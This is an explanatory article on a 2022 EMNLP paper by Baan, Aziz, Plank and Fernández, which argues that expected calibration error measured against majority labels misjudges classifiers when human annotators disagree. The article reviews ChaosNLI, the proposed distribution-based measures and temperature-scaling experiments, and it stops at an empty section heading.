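# Raquel Fernández and co-authors on measuring calibration when human annotators disagree

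## Annotator disagreement and the usual test of a classifier's confidence

*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (2022), by Joris Baan, Wilker Aziz, Barbara Plank and Raquel Fernández, is about how researchers check whether a text classifier's confidence can be trusted. The usual check compares that confidence with how often the classifier is right, treating the answer most people chose as the right one. The authors argue that this check gives wrong results when people legitimately disagree about the answer, and they propose comparing the classifier's probabilities with the spread of human answers on each item.

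Baan and colleagues presented the paper in December 2022 at EMNLP, one of the main conferences in natural language processing (NLP). Fernández is professor of computational linguistics and dialogue systems at the University of Amsterdam, but has been on extended leave since April 2026 to work as a research scientist at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, according to her university page. Aziz was at the same university, and Baan was a doctoral researcher there. ELLIS, a European network for AI research, lists Baan's project as *Interpretable uncertainty in NLP systems using human uncertainty*. Fernández was its primary host, and Plank, of LMU Munich and the IT University of Copenhagen, was its exchange host. The project ran from October 2021 to September 2025 and aimed to measure human uncertainty by gathering several people's labels for the same item, then to see whether models'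 uncertainty comes close to it.

### Natural language inference and its disputed items

The paper's test case is natural language inference. Each item is a pair of short texts, a premise and a hypothesis. An annotator labels the item "entailment" if the hypothesis follows from the premise, "contradiction" if it conflicts with the premise, and "neutral" if it does neither.

The relevant items come from two large English data sets, SNLI and MNLI. For SNLI, annotators read a photograph's caption and wrote one hypothesis that was definitely true, one that was possibly true and one that was definitely false. *SHALA-LLM* (2026), a study of training language models on ambiguous labels, describes how MNLI extends this method to a wider range of spoken and written text. Each hypothesis therefore had an intended label from the start, but other readers often disagree with that label.

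One example in the paper pairs the premise "An elderly woman crafts a design on a loom" with the hypothesis "The woman is sewing." Of 100 annotators, 35 chose entailment, 31 neutral and 34 contradiction. Presumably some counted any work with thread as sewing, while others considered weaving a different craft. In another example, the premise is that a man running a marathon talks to his friend, and the hypothesis is "There is a man running." All 100 annotators chose entailment.

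Data sets commonly reduce such votes to the majority label, the one most annotators chose, and treat it as the correct answer. This loses nothing for the marathon runner, but for the loom it hides the fact that the label led by only one vote.

Under the definition used in formal logic, one could argue that a third of the annotators got the loom example right and the rest got it wrong, since a premise entails a hypothesis only if the hypothesis holds in every possible world where the premise does. NLP researchers have rarely used that definition. Their working definition is based on what a human reader would typically infer, given ordinary language and background knowledge. Some linguists wanted stricter rules, while others thought that annotators should judge naturally and that programs should model whatever inferences people make. The field gradually moved to the second view. If human readers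 are the standard, it is hard to dismiss a split among careful readers as a mistake by two thirds of them.

### Whether the disagreement is carelessness

The readers have to be careful, though, and crowdworkers paid by the batch may not be. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) tested this in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*. They took 100 pairs from each of five data sets and had 50 crowdworkers rate each pair on a sliding scale for how likely the hypothesis was. After dropping unreliable workers and unusable pairs, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

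They reasoned that if disagreement were only noise around one true answer, the ratings of a pair would form a single hump. To test this, they fitted two models to most of a pair's ratings, one restricted to a single bell curve and one free to use several, and checked which better predicted ten ratings they had held back. For 20 per cent of the pairs, the freer model found a second hump with more than a fifth of the weight. Where it used extra humps, they mostly carried over to the held-back ratings, which would not happen if they were noise. In one pair with a second hump, people disagreed about whether swatting something has to be forceful. Most pairs, however, showed consensus around one answer, so the result supports a claim about only a sizeable minority of items.

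More context did not reduce disagreement either. In ratings collected by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, the average variance rose from 0.34 for single words to 0.41 for the sentences containing them and 0.56 for whole paragraphs. They call this comparison exploratory because longer texts also take more effort to rate.

The data set that Baan and colleagues use, ChaosNLI, came a year later. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, collected 100 new votes for each of 4,645 existing items: 1,514 from SNLI, 1,599 from MNLI and 1,532 from a related task, αNLI, in which annotators pick the likelier of two explanations for a sequence of events. They did not sample the SNLI and MNLI items at random. Those items already had five votes each, and Nie and colleagues kept the ones where only three of the five agreed with the majority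 label. (Baan and colleagues describe this filter as covering all three parts, but the αNLI part is a complete development set. Their experiment does not use it.)

ChaosNLI therefore over-represents disputed cases. Its SNLI items make up about 15 per cent of the SNLI development set. In a pilot, Nie and colleagues gathered 50 votes on each of 100 SNLI items whose original five annotators had all agreed. The average entropy of those votes, a measure of spread that is zero when everyone agrees, was 0.31, against 0.80 for the SNLI items in ChaosNLI. Results on ChaosNLI can show how a test behaves when people disagree, but not how often people disagree in ordinary data. The pilot suggests that they disagree much less there than in ChaosNLI, though still more than one would expect from five unanimous votes.

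With 100 votes per item, the majority label differed from the original one for 25 per cent of the selected SNLI items and 32 per cent of the selected MNLI items. In one item, annotators judged whether a woman sitting on a bench wearing headphones is listening to music. Three of the first five annotators chose entailment, but 93 of the larger group of 100 chose neutral.

Nie and colleagues were trying to measure disagreement, so they could not use agreement to judge the quality of the work. Instead, they tested workers on easy items with a known, near-unanimous answer. A worker had to get five of these right before starting, and 39.9 per cent of candidates for the SNLI and MNLI work failed. Those who passed then had to reach 75 per cent on ten to twelve more. After that, each item had a one-in-ten chance of being a hidden check, and the researchers removed anyone whose accuracy on the checks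 fell below 75 per cent or who missed four in a row. Average accuracy on the easy items levelled off at around 92 per cent. A few stray votes in a hundred may therefore be mistakes, and the seven for entailment on the headphones item could be among them, but mistakes at anything like that rate cannot produce the split over the loom.

These checks catch inattention on easy items but miss an annotator who misreads only the hard ones. Asking annotators for their reasons helps catch those errors. In *VariErr NLI*, a study that Plank co-wrote, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four annotators relabel 500 MNLI items from ChaosNLI, choosing one or more labels per item and writing a sentence to justify each. At least a month later, the same four judged all the justifications, including their own, without names attached. They accepted 1,712 of their own 1,933, or 89 per cent. A label counted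 as an error if nobody who had given it still accepted their own reason for it. This rule removed 129 of 878 labels and lowered the average number of labels per item from 1.76 to 1.50. A stricter rule, which required at least two of the other three annotators to accept the reason, lowered it to 1.28. The disagreement therefore includes a fair number of real mistakes, but a good part of it remains after they are removed.

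*Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (Jiang and de Marneffe, 2022) sorts the sources of the remaining disagreement into ten categories. Some involve uncertainty about what a sentence means, and others involve annotators' biases or quirks of the task. A follow-up, *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023), collected annotators' own explanations and found that they disagreed most often because they judged the probability of something differently or took a word in different senses. The loom example looks like a disagreement over the sense of a word.

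Researchers use the term human label variation for disagreement that reflects plausible differences in judgement rather than mistakes. For a single item, the human judgement distribution is the share of a population of annotators that would choose each label. The 100 votes per item in ChaosNLI give a fairly good estimate of this distribution. But the instructions told annotators who felt uncertain to pick the best category anyway, so 35 votes for entailment might come from 35 people who were sure of it or from people who were torn.

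### From scores to confidence

A classifier also produces a distribution over the labels. Baan and colleagues test RoBERTa, a pretrained language model that they train further on SNLI. For each pair of premise and hypothesis, the model computes one raw score per label. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the three results. Scores of 3 for entailment, 1 for neutral and 0 for contradiction become probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042.

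Those three numbers are the predictive distribution. The predicted label is usually the one with the highest probability, here entailment. That probability, 0.844, is the model's confidence.

Ordinary training gives little reason to read the predictive distribution as a forecast of how people would vote, since it typically supplies one label per item and no record of how the annotators split. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski compared the probabilities from BERT, an earlier model of the same family, with their raters' judgements, keeping only pairs on which the model's top label matched the majority. The mismatch, measured as cross-entropy, was 0.37. It would have been about 0.03 if the judgements had been draws from the model's distribution.

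### Calibration and the expected calibration error

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and the frequencies they are meant to match. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70 per cent of the days given a 70 per cent chance of rain. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, gave the definition for classifiers that most later work follows. For every value p between 0 and 1:

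P(the chosen label is correct | confidence = p) = p

Calibration matters in practice because other decisions depend on a classifier's confidence. If a network that detects pedestrians has low confidence, the car should rely more on its other sensors when deciding whether to brake. A diagnostic system with low confidence should refer the case to a doctor. Both systems need a confidence threshold, and a threshold of 0.9 is useful only if predictions made with 0.9 confidence are correct about nine times in ten.

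No one can check the definition at every exact value of p, so researchers sort predictions into M bins of similar confidence and compute the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy over the bins:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here N is the total number of predictions, |Bₘ| is the number in bin m, acc(Bₘ) is the share of the bin's predictions that are correct, and conf(Bₘ) is the bin's average confidence. Take a bin of 100 predictions, all at a confidence of 0.9, of which 80 are correct. Accuracy is 0.8 and the gap is 0.1, so the model is overconfident in this range. Suppose the only other bin holds 100 predictions at 0.6, of which 60 are correct, so its gap is zero. Each bin holds half the predictions and therefore has a weight of 0.5, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05.

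ECE has well-known faults, which Pavlovic (2025) describes in *Understanding Model Calibration*, an introduction for newcomers. Its value can change with the number of bins. A low ECE also does not imply a good classifier. If seven pictures in ten show a cat, a model that answers "cat" every time with a confidence of 0.7 gets a perfect ECE of zero. And because ECE uses only the top probability, it does not distinguish between two models that are equally confident that a road is clear, even if one gives most of the remaining probability to a person and the other to an animal. Pavlovic notes that ECE is still widely used.

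Guo and colleagues found that the neural networks of their day were badly calibrated, usually overconfident, while smaller and older networks had been well calibrated. They suggest, plausibly, that this happens because a large network can keep lowering its training loss after it classifies nearly all its training examples correctly. It does this by pushing its probabilities closer to 1, even when the extra confidence is no longer warranted on new data.

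Their favoured remedy, temperature scaling, divides all the raw scores by one number, the temperature T, before the softmax. With T = 2, the scores 3, 1 and 0 become 1.5, 0.5 and 0, and the probabilities become 0.629, 0.231 and 0.140. Entailment still comes first because dividing by a positive number never changes the order of the scores. The method therefore changes the classifier's confidence without affecting its accuracy. The standard choice of T is the value that gives the recorded labels of a separate validation set the highest likelihood, and finding it takes a fraction of a second. On one image-recognition benchmark, temperature scaling cut the ECE of a 110-layer network from 16.5 to 1.3 per cent.

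Researchers soon applied the practice to natural language inference. Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, measured the calibration of BERT and RoBERTa on that task and two others. Both models were well calibrated on data like their training data, and temperature scaling improved their calibration further. Baan and colleagues follow the same training procedure but dispute how calibration is measured.

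The ECE formula needs a correct label to compute accuracy, and this line of work uses the majority label, so the measure is more exactly a majority-label ECE. On the loom item, a classifier gets full credit for answering entailment and none for answering contradiction, although the two labels are only one vote apart. A classifier that matched the annotators exactly would state a confidence of 0.35 on that item, but the formula would still count its answer as fully correct.

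## Why the majority vote is the wrong yardstick

Baan and colleagues argue that some items have no single correct label, because careful readers legitimately differ. They say a classifier that outputs the human judgement distribution for every item should count as perfectly calibrated, but that majority-label ECE gives it a poor score. If they are right, majority-label ECE is not a sound test of calibration on disputed items.

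The premise that some items lack a single correct label is partly empirical, and the relabelling studies suggest that a sizeable minority of items do. The premise about the ideal classifier is a judgement about what probabilities are for, which the paper states as a requirement without deriving it. The premise about the score follows from arithmetic.

### The oracle's score

The proof uses an oracle classifier, an imagined classifier that outputs the observed human judgement distribution for every item. Its top label is always the one with the most votes, so it always matches the majority label and its accuracy is 1 in every bin. Its confidence on item i is the majority share sᵢ, the fraction of annotators who chose the majority label. The gap in each bin is then 1 minus the bin's average confidence, and the formula for ECE reduces to

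ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) × (1 − conf(Bₘ)) = 1 − (1/N) Σᵢ sᵢ

The oracle's majority-label ECE is 1 minus the average majority share, which comes to 0.25 on the SNLI part of ChaosNLI. This result does not depend on the bins, so better binning, the usual repair for ECE, cannot help. Collecting more votes per item cannot help either, because it only makes the estimate of the average share more precise. The oracle scores zero only if the annotators are unanimous on every item. If they are not, a model that always picks the majority label can reach zero only by assigning 100% confidence to that label on every item, including the loom example.

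A stricter definition of calibration, which checks the probabilities of all the labels and not just the top one, has the same problem. Across all the items for which the oracle outputs 0.6, 0.4 and 0 for the three labels, this definition requires the first label to be correct on 60 per cent and the second on 40 per cent. If the majority vote decides which label is correct, the first is correct on all of these items and the second on none.

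A small example shows which models benefit. Suppose annotators choose between two labels, splitting 90/10 on half the items and 60/40 on the other half. Three models all predict the majority label on every item and differ only in their confidence. The table also gives their sampled-label ECE, which measures accuracy against labels drawn at random from the annotators' votes.

| Model | Confidence on 90/10 items | Confidence on 60/40 items | Majority-label ECE | Sampled-label ECE |
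|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Always 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Always 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Against the majority label, all three models have an accuracy of 1. The oracle's gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.1 and 0.4, which average 0.25. The model with a constant confidence of 0.75 also has a gap of 0.25. The model with a constant confidence of 1 has no gap, so it gets the best score even though it is the least accurate about how people answer.

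When scored against a randomly chosen annotator's vote, predictions are right 90 per cent of the time on the first half of the items and 60 per cent of the time on the second, or 75 per cent overall. The oracle's confidence matches the accuracy in each half, the constant 0.75 matches the overall accuracy, and the constant 1.0 is too high by 0.25. These are expected values, and in a finite sample the accuracies would vary by chance, so even the oracle's calibration error would be slightly above zero.

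### Disagreement as error about a hidden truth

One objection is that disputed items can still have a correct label. Radiologists may disagree about whether a scan shows a malignant tumour, but a biopsy can show whether the tumour is malignant. Their votes are then fallible measurements of a fact, and the share of votes for a diagnosis is not the probability that the diagnosis is right.

An answer's share of the vote can be far from the probability that it is correct. Suppose a question has two answers that are equally likely beforehand, and 100 annotators each have a 60 per cent chance of being right and make their errors independently. If they split 60 to 40, the odds in favour of the majority's answer are (0.6/0.4)²⁰, or about 3,300 to 1. An oracle that reported a confidence of 0.6 would be badly underconfident, and its poor majority-label ECE would correctly reflect that. Real annotators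 often make the same errors, so the true odds would usually be lower, but they still need not be 60 to 40.

*On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) treats the match between vote shares and correctness as something to test. Its worked example has 40 questions, each with four options and answers from 100 annotators. When the votes split 60/20/10/10, the shares are calibrated only if the most popular option is correct on 60 per cent of such questions. Checking this requires an answer key in addition to the votes.

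Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, develop the hidden-truth position for questions with two possible answers. They describe each annotator by two rates: a, the share of truly negative items the annotator labels positive, and b, the share of truly positive items the annotator labels positive. If a fraction m of the items in a bin are truly positive, the annotator will label a fraction a + (b − a)m of the bin positive. Solving for m removes the bias. If a = 0.1, b = 0.8 and the annotator labels 45 per cent of a bin positive, then m is (0.45 − 0.1)/0.7, or half.

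Without the correction, collecting more items generally does not remove the bias, and averaging the votes or taking the majority may not remove it either. The annotators' error rates are usually unknown. With three or more informative annotators, Hanada and Futami can estimate these rates from patterns of agreement if the annotators err independently given the true label and each annotator's error rates do not vary with the model's score.

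Their test on real human labels used CIFAR-10N, a set of 50,000 small images, each with an original reference label and three labels from other people. They reduced the task to telling animals from vehicles and took the probabilities from CLIP, a pretrained model that matches images with text. Adjusting these probabilities to fit the average votes cut the expected calibration error (ECE) against the votes from 2.8 to 0.5 per cent, but raised the ECE against the reference labels from 2.1 to 4.4 per cent. Adjusting them with the corrected votes instead cut the ECE against the reference labels to 0.5 per cent, but raised the ECE against the votes to 4.3 per cent. So if there is a hidden true label, calibrating to the spread of votes can make calibration against that label worse.

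But the method has to assume that disagreement is, in their words, "imperfect measurement rather than equally valid alternative labels". That assumption fits a picture of a truck, or a tumour that a biopsy can classify. It does not fit the loom, where annotators disagree over the word "sewing" and looking at the scene again would not settle the dispute. If some procedure other than collecting more opinions could show which annotators were right, it is reasonable to expect the model's probabilities to match the results of that procedure. Otherwise, the human judgement distribution is a better target than a label that won by one vote.

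Many data sets fall between these cases. The NLI labels that Weber-Genzel and colleagues checked contained both real mistakes and lasting differences. The oracle reproduces both, and Baan and colleagues acknowledge that separating them is an important challenge. Medicine is not purely a hidden-truth field either. *Diagnostic Uncertainty Calibration* (2020) evaluates predicted probabilities against several experts' labels per case and treats the experts' disagreement as something a model should predict. It also points out that the usual calibration measures don't account for uncertainty in the labels. So Baan and colleagues were not quite right when they wrote two years later that work on the limits of calibration had ignored this assumption.

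### Whether the fault lies in ECE

A different objection accepts all three premises but disputes how much follows from them. Baan and colleagues write that the standard definition of calibration, by Guo and colleagues, assumes that every prediction is simply right or wrong, so that all the probability of the true label lies on one class. The definition itself does not require this. Guo and colleagues treat the item X and the label Y as random variables with the joint distribution

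π(X, Y) = π(Y | X) π(X)

An item's label is thus a draw from π(Y | X), which may spread its probability over several labels. If Y is the vote of a randomly chosen annotator, π(Y | X) is the human judgement distribution. Among items where the oracle's confidence is p, a random vote then matches the oracle's answer with probability p, so the oracle is perfectly calibrated under the original definition.

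Researchers introduce the assumption of a single right answer when they use the majority label as Y, as Baan and colleagues do when they restate the definition. Their criticism therefore applies to a common practice but not to the definition. This also means that a data set with one label per item, each from a randomly chosen annotator, is already suitable for estimating sampled-label ECE. A data set becomes unsuitable when its builders collect several votes per item and keep only the majority label.

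The oracle in the example is calibrated when the target is a random annotator's vote but underconfident when it is the majority's choice, so an ECE value means little unless its target is clear. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026), a study of language models used as annotators, computes ECE against four targets, including an individual human's label and the human majority label, and names the target each time.

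The effect of this choice depends on how much annotators disagree. Replacing the majority label with a random vote can change whether a prediction counts as correct only when the two labels differ, so in expectation the two versions of ECE can differ by at most 1 minus the average majority share. The difference equals this limit for the oracle. If 97 annotators in 100 agree on the average item, the limit is 0.03, so majority-label ECE is still a fair approximation when annotators rarely disagree.

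Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, keep ECE but draw each item's label from the annotators' distribution. They compute ECE on the drawn labels and average the result over 100 such draws. They present this as a complement to the criticism by Baan and colleagues. They keep ECE because it shows how overconfident a model would look to a user who gets one person's label for each item.

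Tao and colleagues illustrate the danger of the majority label with an artificial data set of points in three clusters. Two clusters have a single undisputed label each, while in the middle cluster annotators split 70/30, so the majority label is always the same. They trained a small network on the majority labels and then applied temperature scaling, also fitted to majority labels. Majority-label ECE fell from 3.25 to 1.11 per cent, but sampled-label ECE rose from 6.26 to 9.64 per cent. Two other standard methods gave sampled-label ECEs of 9.70 and 9.65 per cent. A model that was certain of the majority label everywhere would be overconfident by 30 percentage points on the middle cluster. If that cluster holds a third of the points, the model's sampled-label ECE would be 10 per cent, so all three methods had removed nearly all sign of the disagreement from the network's predictions.

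This happens because temperature scaling chooses the T that makes the recorded labels most likely. Some disputed items have a majority label with a share q of the votes. If only majority labels are recorded, they become more likely as the model's probability for the majority label approaches 1, so these items always pull T down, which raises confidence. If the votes are recorded, the best probability for the majority label is q, so the items pull T up when the model is already more confident than that. The chosen T is a compromise among all the items, but under these conditions it is lower with majority labels than with votes. In the artificial example, majority labels gave a T of 0.62, and a value below 1 increases confidence. For one network on CIFAR-10H, a set of images with about 51 human labels each, T was 2.03 with majority labels and 3.18 with the full set of votes.

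Real models fared better than the artificial example suggests. Tao and colleagues tested two models on each of four data sets, two of which had simulated annotators. Temperature scaling with majority labels lowered sampled-label ECE in all eight cases, because the models were so overconfident at the start that even a T that was too low helped, though not enough. For a large version of RoBERTa on ChaosNLI, sampled-label ECE fell from 27.8 to 10.6 per cent with majority labels and to 3.2 per cent with the full distribution of votes. Scaling with majority labels usually leaves a model overconfident, but it need not make calibration worse.

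The correction works with only one vote per item. When Tao and colleagues fitted T to a single randomly drawn vote per item, the resulting ECE was within 0.6 percentage points of the ECE from the full distribution in all eight cases. On CIFAR-10H, one network's ECE was 1.53 per cent with one vote per image, 1.51 per cent with all the votes, and 4.29 per cent with majority labels. One vote is a very noisy guide to how people see a particular image, but the method fits only one number to 5,000 images, so the noise averages out. The vote does have to come from a randomly chosen annotator, because a label agreed on by a committee would bring the bias back.

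Leznik (2026), in *Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)*, avoids the random draws. For tasks with two labels, this measure compares the average predicted probability in each bin with the average soft label, such as the share of annotators who voted "yes". Leznik also proves a two-label version of the oracle result: when a threshold turns soft labels into hard ones, the ECE of a model that matches the soft labels exactly can stay above zero however large the sample. But Leznik acknowledges that this model's ECE tends to zero when the hard labels are random draws, which again suggests that the majority label causes the problem.

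### What an average over items hides

Changing the label does not fix everything. In the table, sampled-label ECE is zero for both the oracle and the model that always predicts 0.75. That model is wrong by 0.15 on every item, too low on the 90/10 items and too high on the 60/40 ones. All its predictions fall into the same bin, where the errors cancel. Leznik's measure also misses these errors, because the average soft label in that bin is 0.75 too. The oracle's predictions could be used to pick out contested items for a second reader, but this model's could not.

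This is a better reason to look beyond ECE than the oracle's bad score, because it holds whichever label one uses. Baan and colleagues ask for more than calibration in the usual sense. For every item x and every label c, they want the model's probability to equal the probability that a person would choose that label:

P(Y = c | X = x) = f_c(x)

Researchers can check a model's calibration on each item, because they can ask 100 people to label the same sentence pair. Nobody can check a weather forecast for a particular Tuesday this way, because that day happens only once.

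Tao and colleagues report the Brier score alongside ECE. Here it is the sum of the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the vote shares, averaged over items. It is 0 for the oracle and 0.045 for the model that always predicts 0.75. This check requires more annotation, because one random vote per item is enough to fit a temperature but not to tell whether annotators would have split 90/10 or 60/40.

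## Comparing a model with the spread of human judgements

Baan and colleagues require a classifier to match the human judgement distribution exactly on every item. No real classifier will do this, so they propose three measures of how far a classifier falls short. Since nobody can ask the whole population, all three compare the model's probability for each label c, f_c(x), with the observed share of the votes, π̄_c(x).

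### DistCE, EntCE and RankCS

The strictest measure is the human distribution calibration error, or DistCE. It is the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is half the sum of the absolute differences:

DistCE(x) = ½ Σ_c |f_c(x) − π̄_c(x)|

DistCE runs from 0 to 1 and equals the amount of probability that would have to move between labels to make the distributions match. Suppose a model gives the loom item probabilities of 0.844 for entailment, 0.114 for neutral and 0.042 for contradiction. The annotators' shares were 0.35, 0.31 and 0.34. Compared with the annotators, the model puts 0.494 too much on entailment, 0.196 too little on neutral and 0.298 too little on contradiction, so DistCE is 0.494.

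The human entropy calibration error, or EntCE, compares only how spread out the distributions are:

EntCE(x) = H(f(x)) − H(π̄(x)), where H(p) = −Σ_c p_c log p_c

A positive value means that the model's predictions are more spread out than the annotators' judgements, and a negative value means that the model is overconfident. One line in the paper's appendix reverses these meanings, but the discussion of the results is consistent with the equation. Positive and negative errors would cancel out in an average, so the paper's main results use the absolute value.

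RankCS, the human ranking calibration score, is the share of items on which the model puts all the labels in the same order as the annotators:

RankCS = (1/N) Σₙ [order of f(xₙ) = order of π̄(xₙ)]

The bracket is 1 if the orders match and 0 if they don't.

EntCE can be zero for a model that is badly wrong. If annotators split 10/80/10 and the model predicts 80/10/10, the entropies are equal, so EntCE is zero, but DistCE is 0.7. Pavlovic and Poesio (2024), in *Understanding The Effect Of Temperature On Alignment With Human Opinions*, found a few real cases of this when comparing GPT-3.5 with people's judgements of offensive text.

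RankCS ignores the size of the probabilities, so a model that gives entailment a probability of 0.98 can get full credit on an item where the annotators split 36/33/31. A single vote can also change the score, as in the loom example. The paper does not specify how to handle ties, although they occur in every unanimous item, where two labels get no votes. DistCE avoids these problems, but it does not show the direction of an error. On a 60/40 item, predictions of 0.5 and 0.7 for the majority label both score 0.1.

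The earlier example, in which half the items split 90/10 and half 60/40, shows how the measures differ:

| Model | Mean DistCE | Mean absolute EntCE (bits) | RankCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Always 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Always 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.72 | 1 |

DistCE measures the size of the error on each item before averaging, so unlike sampled-label ECE, it distinguishes the oracle from the model that always predicts 0.75.

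### Temperature scaling on ChaosNLI

The paper's experiment tests a claim from earlier the same year. In *Capture Human Disagreement Distributions by Calibrated Networks for Natural Language Inference*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022) argued that a well-calibrated model already captures how people disagree, so researchers could use a cheap method such as temperature scaling instead of paying for many labels per item.

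Baan and colleagues trained RoBERTa on SNLI and tested it on the SNLI part of ChaosNLI, averaging over three runs with different random seeds. For temperature scaling they used T = 2.0, the value that gave the lowest majority-label ECE on the test items. They chose it on the test data, which is normally bad practice, because they wanted an upper limit on what the method could achieve. It is an upper limit only for ECE, since another temperature might have given a lower DistCE.

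| Measure | RoBERTa | RoBERTa, T = 2.0 | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against the majority label | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Majority-label ECE | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| RankCS | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Mean absolute EntCE | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| Mean DistCE | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.00 |

As expected from the arithmetic, the oracle has a worse majority-label ECE than either version of RoBERTa. Temperature scaling removes about 80 per cent of RoBERTa's ECE but only about 15 per cent of its DistCE. RankCS stays the same because temperature scaling doesn't change the order of the labels.

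Part of the problem was that the model went from too certain to too uncertain, with its average signed EntCE rising from −0.26 to 0.12. Annotators rarely give many votes to the least popular label, but a higher temperature moves probability to every unlikely label, including that one. Zhou, Nie and Bansal (2021) had already seen a similar effect in *Distributed NLI*, where their recalibration method brought predictions closer to the human distributions overall but predicted too much disagreement.

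Temperature scaling also helps some items at the expense of others, because it applies the same T to every item and cannot add information about which ones people dispute. Suppose the model gives 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042 for both the loom and the marathon runner, and all 100 annotators chose entailment for the runner. With T = 2, the probabilities become 0.629, 0.231 and 0.140. DistCE falls from 0.49 to 0.28 on the loom but rises from 0.16 to 0.37 on the runner, so the average does not change. In their own data, Baan and colleagues likewise found fewer very large errors after scaling, but also fewer items on which the model was almost exactly right.

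### How good a model could be

A DistCE of 0.22 is hard to judge without something to compare it with, so Fernández and her co-authors drew 20 of the 100 votes on each item and treated each label's share of those votes as the prediction of a very good classifier. They did this twice, scored both sets of predictions against all 100 votes, and compared the resulting distributions of errors with RoBERTa's.

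The two human samples had almost identical error distributions, with a total variation distance of 0.022. The distance between a human sample and RoBERTa was 0.500, or 0.454 after temperature scaling. About 45 per cent of the items would therefore have to move to a different error range for the scaled model's errors to be distributed like those of 20 people.

Fernández and co-authors also report that the models' Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of difference between distributions, was 150 to 170 times that between the two human samples. This ratio is less informative. Both human samples came from the same procedure, so their divergence was bound to be close to zero, and dividing by it gives a huge ratio. The comparison also slightly favours the human samples, because their 20 votes are among the 100 used for scoring. On a 60/40 item, this lowers their average error from about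 0.10 to 0.08, which is far too little to explain the gap.

### What Wang and colleagues got right

Temperature scaling did reduce the average human-based errors, as Wang and colleagues had said. Their own results with BERT show larger gains. They measured the Jensen–Shannon distance between the model's and the annotators' distributions, which is zero when the two are identical. On the SNLI part of ChaosNLI, a temperature of 2.0 cut majority-label ECE from 0.134 to 0.024 and the distance from 0.244 to 0.200. On the MNLI part, a temperature of 4.0 cut ECE from 0.297 to 0.030 and the distance from 0.343 to 0.233. They too chose these temperatures on the test data. With temperatures chosen on other data, the distance fell only to 0.227 on SNLI and 0.290 on MNLI.

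The SNLI result may be partly a coincidence. RoBERTa agrees with the majority label on 74 per cent of these items, and on average 75 per cent of annotators chose that label. Lowering the model's average confidence to match its accuracy therefore also brings it close to the average level of human agreement. When a model nearly always predicts the majority label on disputed items, matching its confidence to its accuracy puts that confidence above the level of human agreement.

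Other results in the same paper are evidence that a low ECE is not enough. On SNLI items that had five votes each and were mostly undisputed, setting T = 1.2 lowered ECE from 0.019 to 0.004 but raised the distance from 0.165 to 0.174. Wang and colleagues suspect that five votes are too few to estimate the human distribution well. This is plausible, but softening a model's predictions would also move them further from the judgements of annotators who really do agree.

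They also compared training on real vote shares with label smoothing, which gives every training item the same artificial uncertainty, such as 0.8 for the recorded label and 0.1 for each of the others. On the SNLI part of ChaosNLI, smoothing gave the lower ECE (0.029 against 0.051), but real votes gave the lower distance (0.192 against 0.233). On the MNLI part, stronger smoothing did better on both measures. Simple methods such as label smoothing can therefore compete with real votes on average distance, at least when there are only five votes per item.

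The experiment by Baan and colleagues is small, covering one model and one task, on items that Nie and colleagues selected for disagreement. A further test on the MNLI part of ChaosNLI showed similar trends, but Baan and colleagues call their study of temperature scaling preliminary. The results show that ECE can improve greatly while most of the mismatch with annotators remains, but not how often that happens.

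### Whether DistCE is a proper scoring rule

Baan and colleagues say one advantage of DistCE is that it is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true distribution. This is true if the model is scored against the true distribution, because the distance is zero only when the two match. But it is false under the standard definition, where the model is scored against outcomes drawn from that distribution.

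Take an item on which people split 60/40, and score a prediction p for the majority label against one randomly chosen vote. DistCE is 1 − p if the vote is for the majority label and p if it isn't, so its expected value is

0.6(1 − p) + 0.4p = 0.6 − 0.2p

When DistCE is measured against single votes, a prediction of 0.6, which matches the annotators' split, scores 0.48, while a prediction of 1.0 gets a better (lower) score of 0.40. DistCE then rewards the same overconfidence as majority-label ECE.

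The Brier score, which adds up squared differences, does not have this fault. Its expected value for a prediction of p is 0.6 × 2(1 − p)² + 0.4 × 2p², which is lowest at p = 0.6, where it equals 0.48, and rises to 0.80 at p = 1.0.

More votes per item reduce the problem for DistCE. With two labels, the prediction with the best expected DistCE is the median of the vote share that annotators would produce. If five annotators vote on an item whose true split is 90/10, that median is 1.0, so predicting 1.0 gives an expected DistCE of 0.100, which is better than the 0.118 for predicting the true share of 0.9. With 100 votes, the median is within 0.01 of the true share. The problem therefore makes little difference on ChaosNLI, but it matters for data sets with a handful of votes per item, which are much more common.

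A perfect model also scores higher when each item has fewer votes. On an item with a true 60/40 split, its expected DistCE is about 0.17 with five votes and 0.04 with 100. A score of 0.17 might therefore come from a perfect model on one data set and a poor one on another. RoBERTa's 0.22 is well above what chance would produce with 100 votes, even on the loom item, where a perfect model would average about 0.06.

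Sampling noise also affects the Brier score, but it adds the same amount to every model's expected score (0.48/n for a 60/40 item with n votes), so it does not change which model is best on average. That makes the Brier score the safer choice for data sets with few votes.

### Training on the votes

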